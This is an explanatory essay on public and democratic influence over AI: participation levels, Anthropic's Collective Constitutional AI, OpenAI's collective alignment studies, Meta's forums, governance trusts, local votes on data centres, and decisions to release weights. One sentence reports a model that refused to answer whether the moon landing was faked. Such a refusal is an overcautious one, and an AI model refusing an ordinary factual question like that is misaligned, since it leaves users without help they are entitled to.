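People who can run and alter a model do not need to persuade its developer, who can ignore a petition for years. They can build the version they want and show that it works, as Perplexity did when it retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions censored in China. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights give more people meaningful influence over how AI is developed, evaluated and governed. A working alternative is also useful in politics. If a company tells legislators that a safeguard would ruin its product, someone who has added that safeguard to a similar model can prove the company wrong.

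This reply is strong when the people who choose a model also live with the results, but much weaker when someone else makes the choice. If a landlord uses a model to screen tenants, a rejected tenant gains nothing from being able to download a fairer one, because the landlord chooses which model to use.

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that most choices about AI should be left to individual users. They see a stronger case for deciding collectively when the burdens fall on third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort.

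### How much power a company gives up

Companies have run several exercises they describe as democratic. Ovadya and colleagues rank such exercises by how much of a decision the company or a government hands over. Their example is a set of rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them |
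| 1 | Informs | A panel makes recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them |
| 2 | Specifies | A panel writes rules that apply unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds | A panel writes rules that the company cannot veto, provided they are feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding panel meets whenever a set event occurs, such as the launch of a new model |
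| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how panels meet |

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues point out that giving binding power to poorly informed or unrepresentative participants can lock in a bad decision.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written set of principles for how the models should behave. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

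The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

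A simple majority vote would have let a large group overrule a small one. The researchers instead used software to sort participants into groups with similar voting patterns. It found two groups, and the score for each statement was the product of their rates of agreement:

*score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees*

A statement that 90% of one group and 85% of the other accept scores 0.77, above the cut-off of about 0.72. One that 99% of the first group but only half of the second accept scores 0.50 and would be left out. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

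About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and religion. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

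The public's version did worse on some measures. Human raters found it slightly less harmless, by 22 Elo points, which means it would lose about 53% of comparisons. It also matched the opinions of every American political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

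The participants had real influence over the text, but only in answering a question the researchers had framed. For example, the researchers removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because training on principles could not give the model that ability. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model or release the weights of this one.

The model trained on the public's constitution remained a research project. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of that constitution's clauses to train a model it later released. The clause, on respect for disability rights, went into the constitution for Claude 3. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at level 1, and say it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set in advance how it would accept or reject the results.

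Anthropic has since written a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, which the company presents as a description of its own intentions for Claude and as the final authority on them. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Expert advice may well improve the document, but it does not give the public a vote on it.

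### OpenAI's grants and what followed

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. The company then began its own studies. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilots with around 1,000 people. The Model Spec is OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's constitution.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller study, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and differed from them most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy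 theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it concedes that the model doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, so the model may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. It had reasons to be careful, since people who judge one answer at a time may not consider the effects of a model giving that answer to millions. But it never asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant, so this exercise also belongs at level 1. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described collective alignment as a way to collect public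 feedback.

OpenAI published about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, most of them written by participants, in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context. A company has to pick one default, but anyone with an open-weight model could use the same data to train two versions and let people choose between them.

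### Meta's community forums

Meta has run its forums since 2022 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta chooses the topic and the countries, and the lab and polling firms recruit a representative sample in each. Participants read background material, discuss it in online groups of eight to ten, question experts, and fill in the same survey before and after. The 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and the 2024 forum had 887 in five other countries.

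These participants had more time to think and argue than OpenAI's, but no more power. Meta uses the results to "inform" its decisions. Its page about the forums names one product change, mute assist, which automatically detects speech in its virtual worlds. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says that, after criticism, the organisers promised to disclose more about how Meta uses the results and to report back to past participants.

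Newer exercises have involved more companies, but their results are still not binding. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes one held in November 2025 with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, accepted AI agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to agents acting independently if users had to give final approval. None of the companies committed to following these views. The Collective Intelligence Project now surveys people in many countries. Its *Democracy and AI* lists Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes among those that have used its findings as advice.

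Elsewhere, Meta has accepted binding decisions from its Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on whether an individual post stays up. Ovadya and colleagues count this as level 4. But the board's opinions on wider policy are only advice, and Meta did not design the board's membership to represent the public.

### Boards, trusts and the law

A company can also change who controls it, and Seger and colleagues describe several ways to do so. The mildest is to become a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors have clearer legal grounds to put a public purpose ahead of profit. The directors still decide what that purpose requires, and they don't have to consult anyone.

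A trust can go further by appointing a company's directors. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, created a Long-Term Benefit Trust with the power to choose a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which should make them more willing to put safety before revenue. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in 2025, under a non-profit foundation that appoints its board. The public elects neither Anthropic's trustees nor the foundation's directors.

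Seger and colleagues suggest ways to give the public a say. A trust run by a committee of citizens chosen by lot could hold a "golden share", which outvotes all the others. Alternatively, citizens chosen by lot could elect an oversight board from a list drawn up by elected officials such as state governors. Two or three board members could promise to vote however a citizens' assembly or public poll decided. These arrangements would give ordinary people binding power over a company's decisions, including whether to publish its weights. Investors would have to agree to them, and a company that has to raise billions of dollars for computing power has little freedom to go against its investors' wishes.

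A legislature can act without the company's consent. It can forbid certain uses, require tests, or make developers obtain permission before they release a large model, as Seger and colleagues suggest. Elected representatives make these decisions and courts enforce them. Governments can also fund their own models, as Switzerland has done.

Ovadya and colleagues think law is crucial but not enough. Companies know more about their models than regulators do and can act faster, and politicians may want to entrench their own power. Seger and colleagues worry that the industry will influence the rules meant to restrain it. Law also gives only some of the public a say, since American voters can change the law that governs Claude but a user in Kenya cannot.

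### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in American towns and counties showed how much influence people can have without any access to a model. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, as Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports. CNBC described all of them as restrictions, but some would have helped the industry. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, gives a breakdown:

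| What voters did | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Approved partial bans, such as bans on large data centres only | 12 |
| Approved six-month pauses | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes on large projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved advisory statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected advisory statements of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps that would have helped data centres | 6 |
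| Rejected a review requirement, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 |

The industry's side won only in Harwood. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, but the other 32 were legally binding, unlike any of the AI companies' consultations. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the voters' concerns were local: water, electricity, land and noise. Voters could judge these issues without knowing anything about a model's weights.

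Such votes can determine whether a company builds in a particular place, how large the site is and what terms apply. In Grove City, Ohio, residents must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water daily. In OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026), a land-use expert says local governments are "really the only ones who can turn down" a data centre project.

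Even local voters' power to block data centres has limits. About 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, supported a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Nine days later Prologis, which is building a 250-megawatt data centre there, sued the city. The company argues that the ban cannot lawfully apply to a project that already has permits and is substantially built (Giella 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). A developer that loses such a case can look for another town. City restrictions have less force than a state or national ban (Canary Media, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*), though at least 11 states were considering pauses of their own earlier in the year.

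The votes also don't control what anyone does with the computers. If Trenton keeps out the data centre, its residents will still use models trained elsewhere, with the same behaviour and rules. Voters who want a chatbot to stop flattering teenagers, for example, need a law about chatbots. Enough refusals of data centres across the country could make computing power scarcer and slow the whole industry, including careful developers, careless ones and the companies that host open-weight models.

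### Who decides whether to release a model

Seger and colleagues also argue that the decision to release a model's weights itself affects everyone, and that the public probably ought to have a say in it. At present the developer decides alone. If a company publishes a model that helps people attack hospitals' computers, the patients bear some of the risk, although nobody consulted them.

Supporters of open release can answer that the objection to private power also applies to withholding a model, since that too is one company's decision for everyone. A university in Nairobi did not agree to be kept from studying Claude's internals, and the company that made that choice profits from it.

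Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are released. A public body that disagreed with a decision to withhold weights could therefore still reverse it, but researchers would have lost the years in which they could have used the model.

The two decisions also differ in how many companies have to make them. One release can make an ability available to everyone, whereas keeping it private requires every company that has it to hold back. Suppose ten companies have models with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing its weights. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The company most willing to publish effectively decides for the other nine. A company that withholds its model has less control over whether others get the ability, because a competitor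 may publish something similar within months, but it fully controls who can study that particular model.

A public process could decide whether model weights are released without reviewing every model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, which is too short for a citizens' assembly to learn the subject and reach a view. But an assembly could decide beforehand how much help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is too much, and what benefits would justify taking some risk. Independent testers could then check each model against those limits, and a law could make the result binding. The assembly could also set conditions for withholding weights, such as giving researchers deep access or reconsidering the decision every year.

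Such a process could bind only those subject to the law behind it. An American assembly could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and anyone in the United States could download it within hours. Limits on release would hold only if the countries with leading developers agreed on them. One country can more easily limit how much companies withhold, because it can order those under its own law to give outsiders access to their models.
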